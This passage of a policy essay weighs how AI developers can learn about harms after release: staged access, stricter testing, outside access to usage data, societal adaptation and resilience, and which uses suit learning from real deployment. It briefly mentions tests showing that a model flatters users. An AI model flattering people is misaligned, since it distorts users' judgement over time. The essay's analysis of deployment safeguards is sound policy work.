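| Staged access | Keeps harm small and easier to reverse | Too few people to reveal rare harms |
| Stricter testing before release | Finds some harms before anyone suffers them | Someone has to think of the harm first |
| Outside access to usage data | Makes harm more visible and gives the developer a reason to act | Does not cover models that people run themselves |
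| Societal adaptation | Limits harm that the developer cannot reverse | Slow, and other people bear much of the cost |

Staged access would be more useful if developers treated it as a long trial. A developer could give a new memory feature to a randomly chosen tenth of the volunteers for six months and ask all of the volunteers about their friendships and wellbeing at the start and end. Comparing the two groups would show whether the feature had changed either, which neither a two-week A/B test nor Anthropic's trend data can do. The developer would lose some revenue from the delay, and competitors might release similar features first.

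Stricter tests before release are essential for sudden or irreversible harms, because waiting to discover these harms through use is unacceptable. Such tests are less helpful for slow harms. For example, an hour-long test with a simulated user can show that a model flatters people, but it cannot show how a year of flattery affects a person.

Outside researchers can ask questions that a company has little reason to ask. Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR is a good start, although Anthropic still decided which results to release. In 2022, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. If companies regularly published these statistics using the same definitions, an increase at one company would be much harder to ignore.

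Bernardi and colleagues propose societal adaptation for capabilities that have already spread. This means changing the world around the AI rather than the AI itself. People can make harmful use harder (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). For example, a company could respond to criminals who use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails by hiding employees' contact details, training staff to recognise fraud, and putting false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less.

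The same approach could help with personal advice. Governments could fund counselling so that fewer people have only a chatbot to turn to, doctors could ask patients what a chatbot has told them, and legal aid services could help people who acted on bad advice. These measures would work whichever model a person had used, including one running on their own computer. But they would take years, and taxpayers would pay much of the cost of a problem that developers had helped create.

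Narayanan and Kapoor go further and make resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks, their main approach to catastrophic risks. They regard AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, whose effects people cannot predict in detail, so they want governments to reduce uncertainty and prepare for a range of problems. They warn that drastic restrictions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal. As an example of resilience, they cite the circuit breakers that regulators introduced after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. These pause trading, and they work without anyone having to predict the cause of the next crash.

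Preparing for surprises makes sense given how badly developers have predicted how people will use AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety concerns and regulation to slow the spread of AI wherever mistakes are costly. This is plausible for hospitals. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Hospitals could discover this because they eventually learned which patients had sepsis. But the use of AI for personal advice spread to very many people without any institution deciding to adopt it, and nobody routinely checks how the advice turned out.

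Resilience also means accepting the harm from the first shock. A society can recover from a flash crash, but it would be reckless to rely on recovery alone against an engineered pandemic.

### Which uses are suitable for learning after release?

Learning after release is defensible when users can recognise a mistake quickly, undo it and complain to a developer that will lose customers if it does nothing. Most programming, translation and office work meets this standard, provided people check the results and keep copies of their files. Anthropic's early release of Cowork was reasonable because users can easily notice deleted files and the company could add protection soon afterwards.

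Offering personal advice to adults is defensible only with more safeguards. The developer should follow volunteers for months, compare them with people who do not have the new feature, let outside researchers study the results, and have staff read reports of serious harm. Without these safeguards, the developer would be relying on users to notice changes in their own judgement. The AI can keep answering ordinary questions about a difficult manager or a lease in the meantime, because refusing them would also harm people.

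A general release is not a defensible way to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or whether an open-weight model is dangerous, because the developer may be unable to fix the problems it discovers. It is also not a defensible way to test companion chatbots for children or features meant to deepen a user's attachment. The harm may take years to appear, the people affected may defend the product, and the company earns more as they use it more. A developer that wants to offer such a product should first run a small trial with the informed consent of participants or their parents, and give an independent committee the power to stop it.
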